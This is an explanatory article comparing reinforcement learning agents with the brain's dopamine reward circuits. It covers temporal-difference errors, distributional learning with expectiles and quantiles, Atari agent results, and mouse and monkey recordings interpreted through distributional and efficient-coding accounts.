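# Deep reinforcement learning agents and the brain's valuation circuits

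## What is being compared, and what do reward and value mean?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from the consequences of its own actions. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward over time, without being given correct answers. Animals learn in a similar way, and psychologists studied them long before computer scientists wrote the first algorithms. Pavlov's dogs, for example, began to salivate at a buzzer before any food had arrived. *Dopamine and temporal difference learning* (Dabney and Kurth-Nelson, 2020) describes how, in the mid-1990s, a few researchers who knew both fields noticed that certain midbrain cells, which release the chemical dopamine, fired in a pattern that an existing algorithm also produced.

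Neuroscientists have used artificial agents as models of the brain's reward circuits ever since. The most developed comparisons involve agents that learn the whole spread of possible rewards, whose learning signals resemble the varied responses of dopamine cells; agents that learn how to learn, which some researchers take as a model of the prefrontal cortex; and game-playing networks, whose internal activity can help predict human brain scans. The underlying question is whether a brain and a machine that learn from reward in the same way also come to care about similar things. This question is easy to muddle because "reward" and "value" have technical senses that differ from the everyday ones.

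### Reward, policy and value estimate

*Reward* is the signal that an animal or program learns to increase, such as juice for a monkey in a laboratory or points for a program playing a video game. The *reward function* is the rule that sets how much reward each situation or outcome gives. A person wrote the program's reward function. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) remark in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* that "design goals" take the place of an animal's rewards and punishments in engineered systems.

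Nobody can look up the rule that determines a monkey's reward. The experimenter controls the amount of juice, but how rewarding it is depends on the animal, and Schultz and colleagues point out that a stimulus's appeal can change with the animal's internal state. Alikaya, Rack-Wildner and Stauffer (2017), in *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates*, review experiments that inferred the rule from monkeys' choices between safe and risky amounts of juice. Researchers used these choices to work out what each extra drop was worth to the animal. The monkeys gambled when the stakes were small and grew cautious as the stakes rose, so the curve of value against juice amount steepens and then flattens. The responses of dopamine cells to unexpected juice closely followed that curve.

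A *policy* is the learner's rule for choosing actions, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. The *discount factor* (γ) is a number between 0 and 1 that gives less weight to rewards the further away they are. At γ = 0.9, a reward two steps away counts for 0.81 of its full amount. In *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, Jensen (2023) gives three interpretations of this number. It may express a real preference for earlier rewards, reflect the chance at each step that the situation will end before the reward comes, or just make learning less noisy. Jensen thinks the last interpretation fits standard practice best, because researchers usually evaluate trained agents without discounting.

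A *value estimate*, written V, is a learner's prediction of the reward still to come from a given situation, with later rewards discounted:

V = expected value of (reward now + γ × reward one step later + γ² × reward two steps later + …)

The predicted value of a state depends on the agent's policy as well as on the reward function. Jensen illustrates this with a small grid world in which an agent loses 100 for walking off a cliff, gains 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for any other step. The squares beside the cliff have low value for an agent that moves at random, even when they are close to the goal, because it often falls. With the same reward function, those squares have high value for an agent that follows the best policy.

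*Values* in the ordinary sense are what a person, animal or machine cares about and pursues, whereas a value estimate is a forecast. It can be wrong, and it can change a great deal while the learner goes on pursuing the same things, as the squares by the cliff show. A good forecast also does not establish that the forecaster cares, since a bookmaker can predict a horse race accurately without caring about any of the horses. Researchers do not always separate the two. Schultz and colleagues define reward as the positive value that a creature ascribes to an object, an act or an internal state.

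### The temporal-difference error

A learner that had to wait for every future reward before correcting its predictions would need to remember, all that time, which predictions to correct. Temporal-difference learning avoids the wait. If the value estimates are right, the estimate for the present moment should on average equal the reward that arrives now plus the discounted estimate for the next moment. Any mismatch is an error that the learner can use at once:

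δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

r is the reward received in the step from now to next, and δ is the *temporal-difference error*, the moment-by-moment form of the reward prediction error. The learner then adds δ multiplied by a learning rate to V(now), which moves it a fraction of the way towards the better estimate.

The idea that errors drive learning came from psychology. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and an experimenter then presents a sound with the light before the food, the rat learns nothing about the sound. The light already fully predicts the food, so there is no error to learn from. This effect is called blocking, and the Rescorla-Wagner model of conditioning accounts for it. *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology* (Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths, 2020) explains that the model leaves out timing within a trial because it treats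 each trial as a single event. The temporal-difference error includes that timing.

Suppose a light comes on without warning, and a drop of juice follows after a short wait. The juice counts as a reward of 1, γ is 1, the learning rate is one half, and every value estimate starts at 0. The estimate for the time before the light stays at 0 because nothing predicts the light.

On the first trial, the only error comes with the juice and is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Half of this error is added to the estimate for the wait, which rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the juice is partly expected, so its error is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. There is now also an earlier error, when the light gives way to the wait, because the estimate rises from 0 to 0.5. Half of that error is added to the estimate for the light, which rises to 0.25. On the third trial, the light therefore produces an error of 0.25 when it comes on.

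| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error as the wait begins | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| After full training, juice withheld | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |

The errors in each rewarded trial add up to 1, so training moves the error earlier without changing its total. By the tenth trial, nearly all of it occurs at the light, the only event the learner still cannot predict. If the juice then doesn't arrive, the error at the time it was due is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

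### The circuit

Dopamine neurons are mostly in the midbrain, many of them in a region called the ventral tegmental area. According to Alikaya and colleagues, a rhesus macaque has fewer than 200,000 of them, yet the cells' fibres run throughout the striatum and into the frontal cortex. The striatum is a large structure deep in the brain that receives input from the cortex and helps to select actions. Its lower part includes the nucleus accumbens. Most striatal cells belong to one of two types, D1 and D2, named after the dopamine receptor they carry.

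Two parts of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, matter most for reward: the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, and the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner face of each hemisphere. Subramanian and colleagues cite recordings of prediction errors in both, and of orbitofrontal cells that encode the value of particular juice flavours. So signals about expected reward are spread widely through the brain. Dopamine neurons drew attention first because their activity closely resembled δ.

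### What the 1997 paper matched

Schultz's laboratory had spent years recording from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on, and then received juice. Early in training, most of the neurons gave a short burst just after the juice. After several days, the burst came after the light instead. When the juice failed to come, the neurons' firing fell well below its normal rate at the time the juice was due. All the rows of the table follow this pattern.

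Schultz and colleagues compared these recordings with a simulated temporal-difference learner, whose error signal changed in the same way over training. They also noted that the cells responded alike to apple and juice, but did not give the same bursts to a puff of air on the hand or to salty water. This pattern looks more like a single number for "better or worse than expected" than a description of what happened. The responses appeared in 55 to 80% of the neurons.

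The simulation assumed that each time step after the light came on had its own internal marker with an adjustable weight, which let the model predict when the juice was due. Schultz and colleagues took the learning rule from theory, but they built this representation by hand. They wrote that virtually nothing was known about how a brain keeps such a record.

Another consequence of the rule was also missing from the data for a long time. In the table, the error moves back through the wait from the juice to the light, but recordings seemed to show the response to the juice fading as the response to the light grew. In *A gradual backward shift of dopamine responses during associative learning*, Amo, Yamanaka and colleagues (2020) lengthened the delay between an odour and a drink of water and looked at each mouse separately. The peak of the dopamine signal moved earlier by about 4 milliseconds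 per trial. The published version, *A gradual temporal shift of dopamine responses* (Amo, Matias and colleagues, 2022), reported the shift in both the activity of dopamine cells and the release of dopamine in the striatum.

A similarity between two curves doesn't show how the cells could compute such a signal. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, investigated this in mice, using light to activate cells they had made light-sensitive. They first replaced the water reward with direct stimulation of dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens. An odour that preceded the stimulation gradually came to evoke a dopamine response, and the responses of D1 cells, but not D2 cells, to the odour came to resemble a value estimate. The team then stimulated the D1 cells directly in untrained mice. Dopamine neuron firing rose when the D1 activity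 began, dipped when it stopped, and sank slightly below baseline while it held steady, as δ does when γ is less than 1. The team calculated a discount factor of about 0.53 per second from these responses. An earlier experiment on mice had given 0.56, though another had given roughly 0.9.

This is better evidence than a correlation, since the experimenters set the input and measured the output. But the learned effects were small, with the response to the odour about 5% of the response to unexpected water. Researchers also still dispute whether reward prediction error is the right description of dopamine.

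### What "deep" adds

The simplest agents keep a table with one value estimate for each situation. The table is useless in a situation the agent has never met, even if it closely resembles a familiar one. Designers can instead describe situations by a list of features, but then the agent is limited by the features they choose. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (Botvinick, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reserves the word "deep" for systems in which a many-layered neural network learns the representation itself. The prediction error trains the whole network, so reward shapes what the network extracts from its input as well as what it does. An early example, TD-Gammon, learned strong backgammon in the 1990s by playing against itself, but training tended to collapse or stall when the same method was applied to other problems.

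The deep Q-network, or DQN, made deep reinforcement learning stable. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced this network, which takes screen images from an Atari game and outputs a value estimate for each possible action. Its input is four consecutive grey images, each 84 by 84 pixels. The agent chooses the action with the largest estimate, apart from an occasional random one for exploration. Training replays stored experiences in random order so that the network does not learn from long runs of nearly identical frames. One design exceeded human-level play on 29 of 49 games, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). *Learning to Play* (2026) describes how the designers set the reward by reducing every change in score to −1, 0 or +1, so a large bonus counts for no more than a small one.

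### Rule, representation and reward function

A claim that an agent resembles the brain may be about its learning rule, the representations it learns, or its reward function. Evidence for one kind of resemblance is not necessarily evidence for the others.

The 1997 result, that something in the midbrain behaves like δ, concerns the learning rule. For a match in representation, Botvinick and colleagues cite work by Song and others, who trained a network by reinforcement on a task in which monkeys had chosen between two juices. Without being designed to, some units came to track how much the chosen option was worth, others how much one particular juice was worth, and others which juice was chosen. Neurons in the monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex had shown the same three patterns. But a network and a brain could arrive at similar representations through quite different learning rules, simply because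 the task requires those representations.

The reward function is the easiest of the three to overlook, because it appears in δ only as the letter r. Schultz and colleagues simulated a creature that learned about coloured blocks by temporal-difference learning. It learned to favour blue blocks because they held the most reward, while red blocks held the least. If the amounts had been swapped, the creature would have learned to favour red using the same equation, and its prediction errors during training would have looked much the same.

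In animals, r may not be a single number. Subramanian and colleagues describe an experiment in which flashes of strobe light taught songbirds to avoid a place but did not affect their song, while bursts of noise changed their song but not where they went. A DQN has one reward for everything it learns, and it is not obvious which of the birds' signals to compare that reward with.

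## How does an agent learn a whole distribution of rewards?

The temporal-difference learner in the light-and-juice example keeps one value estimate for each situation. If the amount of juice varies from trial to trial, the estimate settles near the average. The learner therefore predicts 4 drops both for a cue that always brings 4 and for a cue that brings 2 or 6 with equal chance. Distributional reinforcement learning preserves the difference between these cues. The agent learns many predictions for the same situation, some above the average and some below it, which together describe the spread of possible rewards.

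### Two learning rates

An ordinary learner multiplies every error by the same learning rate. In a distributional learner, each predictor has one rate for positive errors and another for negative errors. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, write the rule for predictor i like this:

Vᵢ ← Vᵢ + αᵢ⁺ × f(δᵢ) when δᵢ is above 0

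Vᵢ ← Vᵢ + αᵢ⁻ × f(δᵢ) when δᵢ is 0 or below

When no further reward follows, the error δᵢ is r − Vᵢ, the reward minus that predictor's forecast. The function f sets how much the size of the error matters. We assume for now that f leaves the error unchanged.

Suppose a predictor has a learning rate of 0.15 for positive errors and 0.05 for negative ones, and the reward is 2 or 6 with equal chance. When its prediction is 4, a reward of 6 raises it by 0.15 × 2 = 0.30, while a reward of 2 lowers it by only 0.05 × 2 = 0.10, so the prediction drifts upwards over many trials. The drift stops at 5, where a reward of 6 raises the prediction by 0.15 × 1 = 0.15 and a reward of 2 lowers it by 0.05 × 3 = 0.15.

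The resting place depends only on the ratio τᵢ = αᵢ⁺/(αᵢ⁺ + αᵢ⁻), which is 0.75 here. Doubling both rates would make learning faster and more jittery without moving the balance point. In general, the pushes balance when

τ × (6 − V) = (1 − τ) × (V − 2)

and so V = 2 + 4τ. Predictors with τ at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 settle at 3, 4 and 5. If the reward is always 4, every predictor below 4 meets only positive errors and every predictor above 4 meets only negative ones, so all three end at 4. The gaps between the predictors therefore distinguish a gamble from a sure thing. A reward of 4.5 after the gamble would also produce positive errors in two predictors and a negative error in the third, a pattern that neuroscientists could look for in dopamine cells.

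Researchers call the high predictors optimistic and the low ones pessimistic. Even the most optimistic predictor never settles above 6, the largest reward that occurs. After a million trials, the predictors are still at 3, 4 and 5 even though the agent knows the gamble as well as anyone can, so their spread does not measure the agent's ignorance.

### Expectiles and quantiles

The numbers 3, 4 and 5 are expectiles of the reward. *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues, 2019) defines the τ-expectile as the number q that minimises a weighted average of squared errors, where outcomes above q have weight τ and outcomes below it have weight 1 − τ. When the weights are equal, q is the mean. The slope of a squared error is proportional to the error, so a learner that reduces it step by step takes larger steps for larger errors, which is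 the rule with f(δ) = δ.

Quantiles generalise the median in the same way. The τ-quantile is the point with a share τ of the outcomes below it, and it minimises the average absolute error when errors above and below it are weighted differently. The slope of an absolute error doesn't depend on the error's size, so f(δ) is just the sign of the error, +1 or −1. The predictor now moves up by α⁺ when the reward is higher than its forecast and down by α⁻ when it is lower. These moves cancel when a share τ of the rewards falls below the forecast.

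In the gamble, the reward is equally likely to be above or below any prediction between 2 and 6. If τ is 0.75, a predictor's upward steps are three times as large as its downward ones, so it climbs to 6. If τ is 0.25, the downward steps are three times as large, so it falls to 2. If τ is 0.5, the steps balance anywhere between 2 and 6, because every point in that range is a median.

| τ | Expectile, reward 2 or 6 | Quantile, reward 2 or 6 | Either one, reward always 4 |
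|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.50 | 4 | anywhere from 2 to 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

Expectiles depend on the size of every outcome. If the larger reward rose from 6 to 10, all three expectiles would rise, to 4, 6 and 8, while the lowest quantile would stay at 2. Agents that play Atari games often use a compromise in which f leaves errors between −1 and 1 unchanged and clips the rest to the nearer limit, so strictly speaking they learn neither expectiles nor quantiles. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues got qualitatively similar results in their simulations with several choices of f.

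### When the reward comes later

If rewards arrive over several steps, the learner's target has to include its predictions for the next situation, and those predictions now form a distribution. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, write the relation as

Z(now) has the same distribution as R + γZ(next)

Here Z is the total discounted reward still to come, treated as a random quantity instead of an average, and R is the reward on this step. To get the present distribution, the agent takes the next one, shrinks it towards 0 by the factor γ and shifts it by the reward. Each predictor's error becomes

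δᵢ = r + γVⱼ(next) − Vᵢ(now)

where Vⱼ(next) is a sample from the distribution predicted for the next situation. With quantiles, the agent can use the next situation's predictors themselves as samples, since each of them represents an equal share of the outcomes. It can also go through all of them. An agent with 200 predictors then computes 40,000 errors for a single step.

An agent can't treat expectiles as samples of the reward. Suppose a light comes one step before the cue for the gamble, with no reward in between and γ = 1. The cue's predictors are at 3, 4 and 5. If the agent treats these values as three equally likely outcomes, the light's predictors settle at 3.6, 4 and 4.4, and those one step earlier settle at 3.84, 4 and 4.16. The predictors should be at 3, 4 and 5 in all of these situations, because the reward is still 2 or 6. Rowland and colleagues found the same collapse in a simulated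 chain of situations, where the learned distribution soon shrank to a single point.

Their remedy is to find, before each update, a distribution that has the learned expectiles and sample from it. If the expectiles are 3, 4 and 5, for example, a distribution with an equal chance of 2 or 6 would work. A brain that used expectiles to predict rewards several steps away would need an equivalent calculation. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues say that their algorithm also handles later rewards, but their simulations focused on immediate ones, where the problem does not arise.

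### The Atari agents

Mathematicians had studied distributions of future reward since the 1970s, and earlier work on learning agents used them for particular purposes such as managing risk. Bellemare and colleagues argued in 2017 that agents should learn the distribution for its own sake. Their agent, C51, is a DQN modified to output, for each action, the probabilities of 51 fixed amounts of future reward, evenly spaced from −10 to 10. After each step, the agent takes the distribution predicted for the next state, shrinks it by the discount factor and shifts it by the reward received. It then splits each probability between the nearest of the 51 amounts and trains the network to match the result.

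C51 does not use the rule with two learning rates. That rule came into deep reinforcement learning with Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*. Their agent, QR-DQN, reverses C51's design by fixing the probabilities and letting the amounts move, so that its outputs for each action are 200 quantiles. A year later, Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, made τ an input to the network. Their agent, IQN, can output any quantile instead of a fixed set. They compared the agents on 57 Atari games, with scores as percentages of a human baseline:

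| Agent | What it learns for each action | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | The average | 228% | 79% |
| C51 | Probabilities of 51 fixed amounts | 701% | 178% |
| QR-DQN | 200 quantiles | 864% | 193% |
| IQN | Any quantile | 1,019% | 218% |

The figures for DQN and C51 come from one training run each, those for QR-DQN from three and those for IQN from five. The median is more reliable than the mean, because a few games with enormous scores dominate the mean. Bellemare and colleagues originally reported a mean of 1,010% for C51, then corrected it to 701% after finding that play in one game, Atlantis, had run past the usual 30-minute limit. The median did not change. C51 also outscored DQN in 50 of the 57 games.

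### Why the spread helps an agent that acts on the average

All the agents in the table choose the action with the highest average, so it is not obvious why learning more than the average helps them. Bellemare and colleagues called the improvement surprising and offered several possible reasons, including steadier learning targets and a richer set of predictions.

In *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Castro and Bellemare (2019) gave an ordinary learner and a distributional learner the same experience and compared their average predictions after every update. They proved that several natural distributional updates produce exactly the same averages as ordinary learning when agents keep their predictions in a table or compute them as weighted sums of fixed features. Both learners then choose the same actions, so the extra information makes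 no difference. The proofs cover distributions over a fixed set of amounts, as in C51, but not quantiles.

Experiments by Lyle and colleagues mostly supported this. On two control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a jointed pendulum, ordinary agents learned faster than distributional ones when both used fixed features. The distributional agents did especially badly when there were few features. But when a small neural network learned the features, C51 generally did better than DQN. The team concluded that the benefit comes mainly from better learning in the network's earlier layers, helped by the function C51 uses to turn its outputs into probabilities. A distributional agent without that function did worse.

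Two game screens can have the same average future score even if one leads to a certain, modest gain and the other leads to the player's ship either exploding or clearing the level. Training on the distribution pushes DQN's layers to separate these screens, which training on the average alone does not do. The resulting features may be useful later, in situations where the averages differ. If these features are the main benefit of learning the distribution, distributional errors would help a brain in the same way only if they also shaped its representations.

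*The Value-Improvement Path* (2020) interprets learning the distribution as a set of auxiliary tasks, which are extra predictions that an agent learns alongside its main one. Auxiliary tasks may not need to involve the real reward. In *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (2021), agents performed strongly on Atari games with scarce rewards when they also learned to predict totals of random signals. The same paper notes that much about the mechanism remains unknown.

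One result fits the account less well. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues expected that if the gain came from extra predictions, an IQN trained on only one quantile per update would do about as well as DQN. It learned more slowly at first than versions that used more quantiles, but its later scores on six games were about three times DQN's. So the number of predictions per update doesn't fully explain the gain. This doesn't refute the account, because the agent draws a new τ for each update and so trains on the whole range over time. Better representation learning is still the leading explanation, and the strongest direct evidence for it comes from small control problems.

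### Acting on the spread

An agent can also use the distribution to decide how much risk to take. An agent that compares averages is indifferent between a certain reward of 4 and the gamble on 2 or 6. One that considers only the worse half of the outcomes values the certain reward at 4 and the gamble at 2, so it takes the certain reward.

Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues tried such policies on six Atari games. Two cautious versions of IQN clearly beat the neutral one on Asterix and Assault, although the version that considered only the worst tenth of outcomes did somewhat worse than the neutral one on two other games. A risk-seeking version did much worse on three of the six. The team suggested that caution may help an agent stay alive longer, which raises the score in many games. All these agents had the same reward function, so it alone did not determine how they pursued reward.

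### Distributional learning in 2025 and 2026

Distributional methods now appear in textbooks such as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which lists robotics, finance, computer networks and drone control as areas where the risk of an action can matter as much as its average result. Debes and Tuytelaars (2026), in *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments*, apply the idea to simulated bodies that move under noisy conditions. Their agent learns a distribution of future reward and a distribution of how that reward would change if the situation or action changed slightly. In a medical application, *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a penalty when the predicted outcome distributions for clinically similar people differ greatly. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) cites a recent network that learns quantiles and expectiles together.

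Researchers have also applied the method to language models. A language model trained by reinforcement learning often receives a single reward at the end of a long answer. A second network, called a critic, can estimate at each point how much reward is still to come, which helps to show which parts deserve credit. The critic in *DVPO* (2025) predicts quantiles through several separate outputs and averages them, so that errors in the reward signal do less damage. *DFPO* (2026) computes a temporal-difference error for each quantile by comparing it with the quantile of the same rank at the next step, whereas QR-DQN compares every pair.

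*Q♯* (2025) shows that steering by average reward can miss the best outcome. Some earlier methods steer a language model towards continuations that would earn a high average reward if the original model finished the answer. In the paper's small constructed example, strong steering of this kind always leads to a branch with a reward of 0.1 and misses another branch that contains a path with a reward of 1. The second branch has a lower average because its other paths earn less. A distribution of rewards would record the rare high reward that the average hides.

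Distributional critics are not the default for training language models, and many developers use no critic at all. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports that accurate critics are difficult and expensive to train at this scale, so practitioners turn to simpler methods that don't estimate value. The paper proposes a critic that writes out its reasoning and then gives a value estimate rather than a distribution.

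## Do dopamine neurons encode a distribution of rewards?

If dopamine cells work like the predictors in a distributional learner, a reward close to the average should make some of them fire faster and others slower. In an ordinary temporal-difference learner, all the prediction errors would change sign at the same reward. *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney and colleagues) looked for this difference in mouse recordings that a Harvard laboratory had already published with nearly the opposite conclusion.

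### The recordings and their first reading

In *Dopamine neurons share common response function for reward prediction error*, Eshel, Tian and colleagues (2016) recorded from single cells in the ventral tegmental area of ten mice, five in each of two tasks. They had made the dopamine cells sensitive to light, so they could identify each one by its response to a blue flash.

In one task, thirsty mice received 0.1, 0.3, 1.2, 2.5, 5, 10 or 20 μl of water. The most common amount was 5 μl, which was also about the average. On about half of the rewarded trials, an odour signalled that water was coming but not how much. Recordings from this task covered 40 dopamine cells. Dabney and colleagues report six mice, but their count of cells per animal lists five. In the other task, the amount was always 3.75 μl, and three different odours signalled a 10, 50 or 90% chance of getting it. Recordings from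 this task covered 31 cells.

Eshel and colleagues fitted one curve to the average response to unexpected water, then multiplied it by a single number for each cell. On average, this scaled curve explained 84% of the variance in a cell's responses. Scaling fitted better than shifting each cell's curve along the reward axis, which would have given the cells different thresholds. Cells recorded together also tended to fire more or less than usual on the same trials, which suggests that they share inputs. The team concluded that the cells all signal the same error, some more strongly than others. This would be useful because a brain region could get the whole signal from just a few dopamine cells.

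### Different reversal points

Dopamine cells fire a burst when the water feeder clicks, whatever the amount of water. Eshel and colleagues had averaged firing over the first 600 milliseconds after the reward began. Dabney and colleagues left out the first 200 milliseconds because the burst masks the dips in firing that small rewards cause. They could then estimate each cell's reversal point, the reward size above which its firing rises and below which it falls. Some cells reversed between the two smallest rewards and others between the two largest.

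Noise alone would make the estimates differ, so the team repeatedly split the trials into random halves and estimated the reversal points separately in each. The two sets of estimates correlated at R = 0.58. The difference between cells is clearest in their responses to 5 μl. This reward is so close to the average that an ordinary learner would produce almost no prediction error, yet 13 of the 40 cells fired significantly above baseline and 10 significantly below it. In one mouse, 6 of the 16 cells fired significantly above baseline and 5 significantly below it.

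The result depends heavily on the time window. When Dabney and colleagues repeated the earlier analysis, a common curve explained about 80% of the variance over the full 600 milliseconds but only 40% without the first 200. Even over the full window, the curve fit responses below baseline worst. The two readings are therefore compatible, because the cells share a large burst and differ mainly in how they respond around and below baseline. But a brain region that receives dopamine also receives the burst, and the recordings don't show whether it can separate the burst from the responses that differ between cells.

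The cells also differed in the task with three odours. For each cell, the team set the response to the 10% odour at 0 and the response to the 90% odour at 1, and measured where the response to the 50% odour fell on that scale. In an ordinary learner, it would fall at the same place in every cell, though not necessarily halfway, since the animal might like or dislike risk. In 10 of the 31 cells it was significantly higher than the average across cells, and in 9 it was significantly lower. Chance would have produced about 3 such cells in total.

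Most of these cells were recorded in separate sessions, so they might differ only because the mice expected more water on some days than on others. Licking before the water arrives is a measure of that expectation. Within a session, licking rose and fell with dopamine firing, but differences in licking did not predict which cells were optimistic. Four dopamine cells recorded at the same time also differed in optimism. This is the most direct evidence against that explanation, though four cells is a very small sample.

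If dopamine cells compare rewards with different predictions, the cells that supply those predictions should also differ. Earlier work suggested that neighbouring cells that release the inhibitory chemical GABA supply the prediction that dopamine cells subtract from the reward. In the mouse with the most recordings of these cells, 12 of 36 probable GABA cells responded optimistically to the 50% odour and 11 responded pessimistically.

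### Unequal responses to good and bad surprises

Dabney and colleagues proposed that the unequal weighting of positive and negative errors can be seen in how dopamine cells fire. They fitted one straight line to each cell's responses above its reversal point and another to those below it. They then used the two slopes in place of the learning rates α⁺ and α⁻ to calculate each cell's ratio τ, which should predict its reversal point.

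The ratio averaged 0.48 and varied reliably between cells. Cells with higher ratios also had higher reversal points (P = 8.1 × 10⁻⁵). The team estimated the ratios from one half of the trials and the reversal points from the other half, to keep errors in one measurement from affecting the other.

This correlation is more informative than the spread of reversal points, which other mechanisms can also produce. Dabney and colleagues simulated cells that all shared one prediction but had a constant bias, a response that levelled off and some noise. To their surprise, these cells appeared to have reliably different reversal points, but the correlation with τ was negative. Cells that shared one prediction but scaled positive and negative errors differently could also appear to have different reversal points, without the positive correlation.

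Fitting straight lines could have created a false correlation if the cells' real responses curved strongly, so the team repeated the analysis with a strongly curved function. The correlation remained (r = 0.41, P = 0.006). However, the differences in τ account for only a small part of the cells' responses. Giving each cell its own ratio, instead of one ratio for all, reduced the error in predicting new trials by 3.4%.

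The theory also requires wiring in which an optimistic dopamine cell trains the same predictions that it later receives. Otherwise, the differences between cells would average out. In simulations, the connections could be quite imprecise without destroying the distribution, but when every dopamine cell trained every prediction equally, the system became an ordinary temporal-difference learner.

### Decoding the distribution

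If the cells' reversal points are expectiles, they should contain enough information to reconstruct the rewards the mice had learned to expect. Suppose a cell reverses at 5 and has τ = 0.75. An equal chance of 2 or 6 fits this cell, but a constant reward of 4 does not, because every expectile would then be 4. Many other distributions also fit this cell, and adding cells with different values of τ rules out most of them.

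Dabney and colleagues searched for 100 reward values whose expectiles best matched those of all the cells together. The resulting distribution had several peaks and closely resembled the real distribution of rewards. The same procedure recovered the distribution from a simulated distributional learner but not from an ordinary one.

The team also checked whether any varied set of cells would have worked. Decoding became much worse when they altered the ratios but kept the reversal points the same. The cells' expectiles also fitted the true distribution better than they fitted a flat distribution, the true distribution's mirror image, or a bell curve with the same mean and variance. The search was limited to values within the task's range of rewards, but removing this limit gave similar, though more variable, results.

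For the task with three odours, the decoded distributions closely matched the true chances of reward. This is weaker evidence, because the team could not measure τ in that task. They estimated it by ranking the cells by their responses to the 50% odour, which assumes the relationship between optimism and τ that the theory predicts. In both tasks, successful decoding shows that the cells carry the information, but not that another part of the brain extracts it.

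### Efficient coding

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning in the Brain* (Lowet, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) presents distributional learning as a normative framework for the diversity of dopamine cells, meaning one that explains what the diversity is good for. Another possible benefit of this diversity is efficient coding, a principle from sensory neuroscience. Because a brain has a limited number of cells and can fire a limited number of spikes, it should devote most of them to the stimuli it meets most often.

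Schütt, Kim and Ma (2024), in *Reward prediction error neurons implement an efficient code for reward*, applied efficient coding to dopamine neurons. They proposed that the cells differ because this lets them together convey the size of a reward more precisely. They assumed that each cell has an S-shaped response curve, flat for small rewards, rising through a midpoint and flattening again for large ones. They started with curves spread over an interval from 0 to 1 and mapped that interval onto the range of rewards. They let the mapping, the density of the curves and the height of each curve (the cell's gain) vary, and worked out which combination gives the most information about reward for a fixed average amount of firing.

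In the solution, curves are steeper where rewards are more common. The density of cells and their gain follow these rules:

density of midpoints at reward R ∝ p(R) / (1 − P(R))^(1 − a)

gain of a cell with midpoint R ∝ 1 / (1 − P(R))^a

Here p(R) is how common rewards of size R are, P(R) is the share of rewards no larger than R, and a is a number from 0 to 1. Every value of a is equally efficient. Cells with high midpoints can have high gain because they seldom respond strongly, so the higher gain adds few spikes on average. Schütt and colleagues estimated a at 0.67 for the mouse cells. At that value, a cell with its midpoint at the 90th percentile of rewards has about three times the gain of one with its midpoint at the median.

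The gain explains the link between asymmetry and reversal point. An S-shaped curve bends upwards in its lower half and levels off in its upper half. All the model's cells have the same resting rate. In a low-gain cell, that rate lies high on the curve, so firing drops steeply for rewards below the reversal point and rises gently for those above it. In a high-gain cell, the resting rate lies low on the curve and the asymmetry is the opposite. High-gain cells also have high reversal points, so the model doesn't need unequal learning rates to produce the correlation that Dabney and colleagues found.

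Schütt and colleagues tested their model on 39 of the same 40 mouse cells, leaving out one that never responded above baseline. Besides reproducing the known correlation, the model predicted two relationships they believed were previously unreported. Cells with higher reversal points should have higher gain and shallower curves, and the data showed both patterns (r = 0.64 and r = −0.55). The measured curves were shallower overall than the model predicted, perhaps because noise in the cells' inputs blurred them. The original distributional account does not explain the patterns in gain and slope without additional rules.

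Schütt and colleagues also used recordings by Rothenhoefer and colleagues from two macaques. The monkeys received 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 ml of juice, with different cues for two distributions that had the same average. In one, the three amounts were equally likely, while in the other, 0.4 ml came 11 times out of 15. Responses rose more steeply with the amount of juice under the second, narrower distribution in 31 of 40 recorded cells and 39 of 40 model cells. The model had been fitted to these slopes, so the close match is not strong evidence, but the theory does predict the direction of the change.

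The efficient code partly agrees with distributional learning. Its midpoints follow the quantiles of the reward distribution, and a simple rule with unequal upward and downward steps can put them there. When Schütt and colleagues added rules that adjust slope and gain, the combination learned a nearly optimal code. But in distributional learning the asymmetry makes a cell's prediction high or low, whereas in the efficient code it results from where the resting rate falls on the curve. The efficient-coding model covers only a single, immediate reward and would need changes to deal with discounted future reward.

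### Normalisation

Louie (2022), in *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning*, gets similar results from divisive normalisation, a calculation in which a neuron's response to an input levels off as the input grows. Neuroscientists have found it in many brain areas. A reward R produces the internal signal

U(R) = Rⁿ / (σⁿ + Rⁿ)

where σ is the reward that produces half the maximum signal. With n = 2, the curve bends upwards for rewards well below σ and flattens for those above it. Each model cell learns the average of U with one ordinary learning rate.

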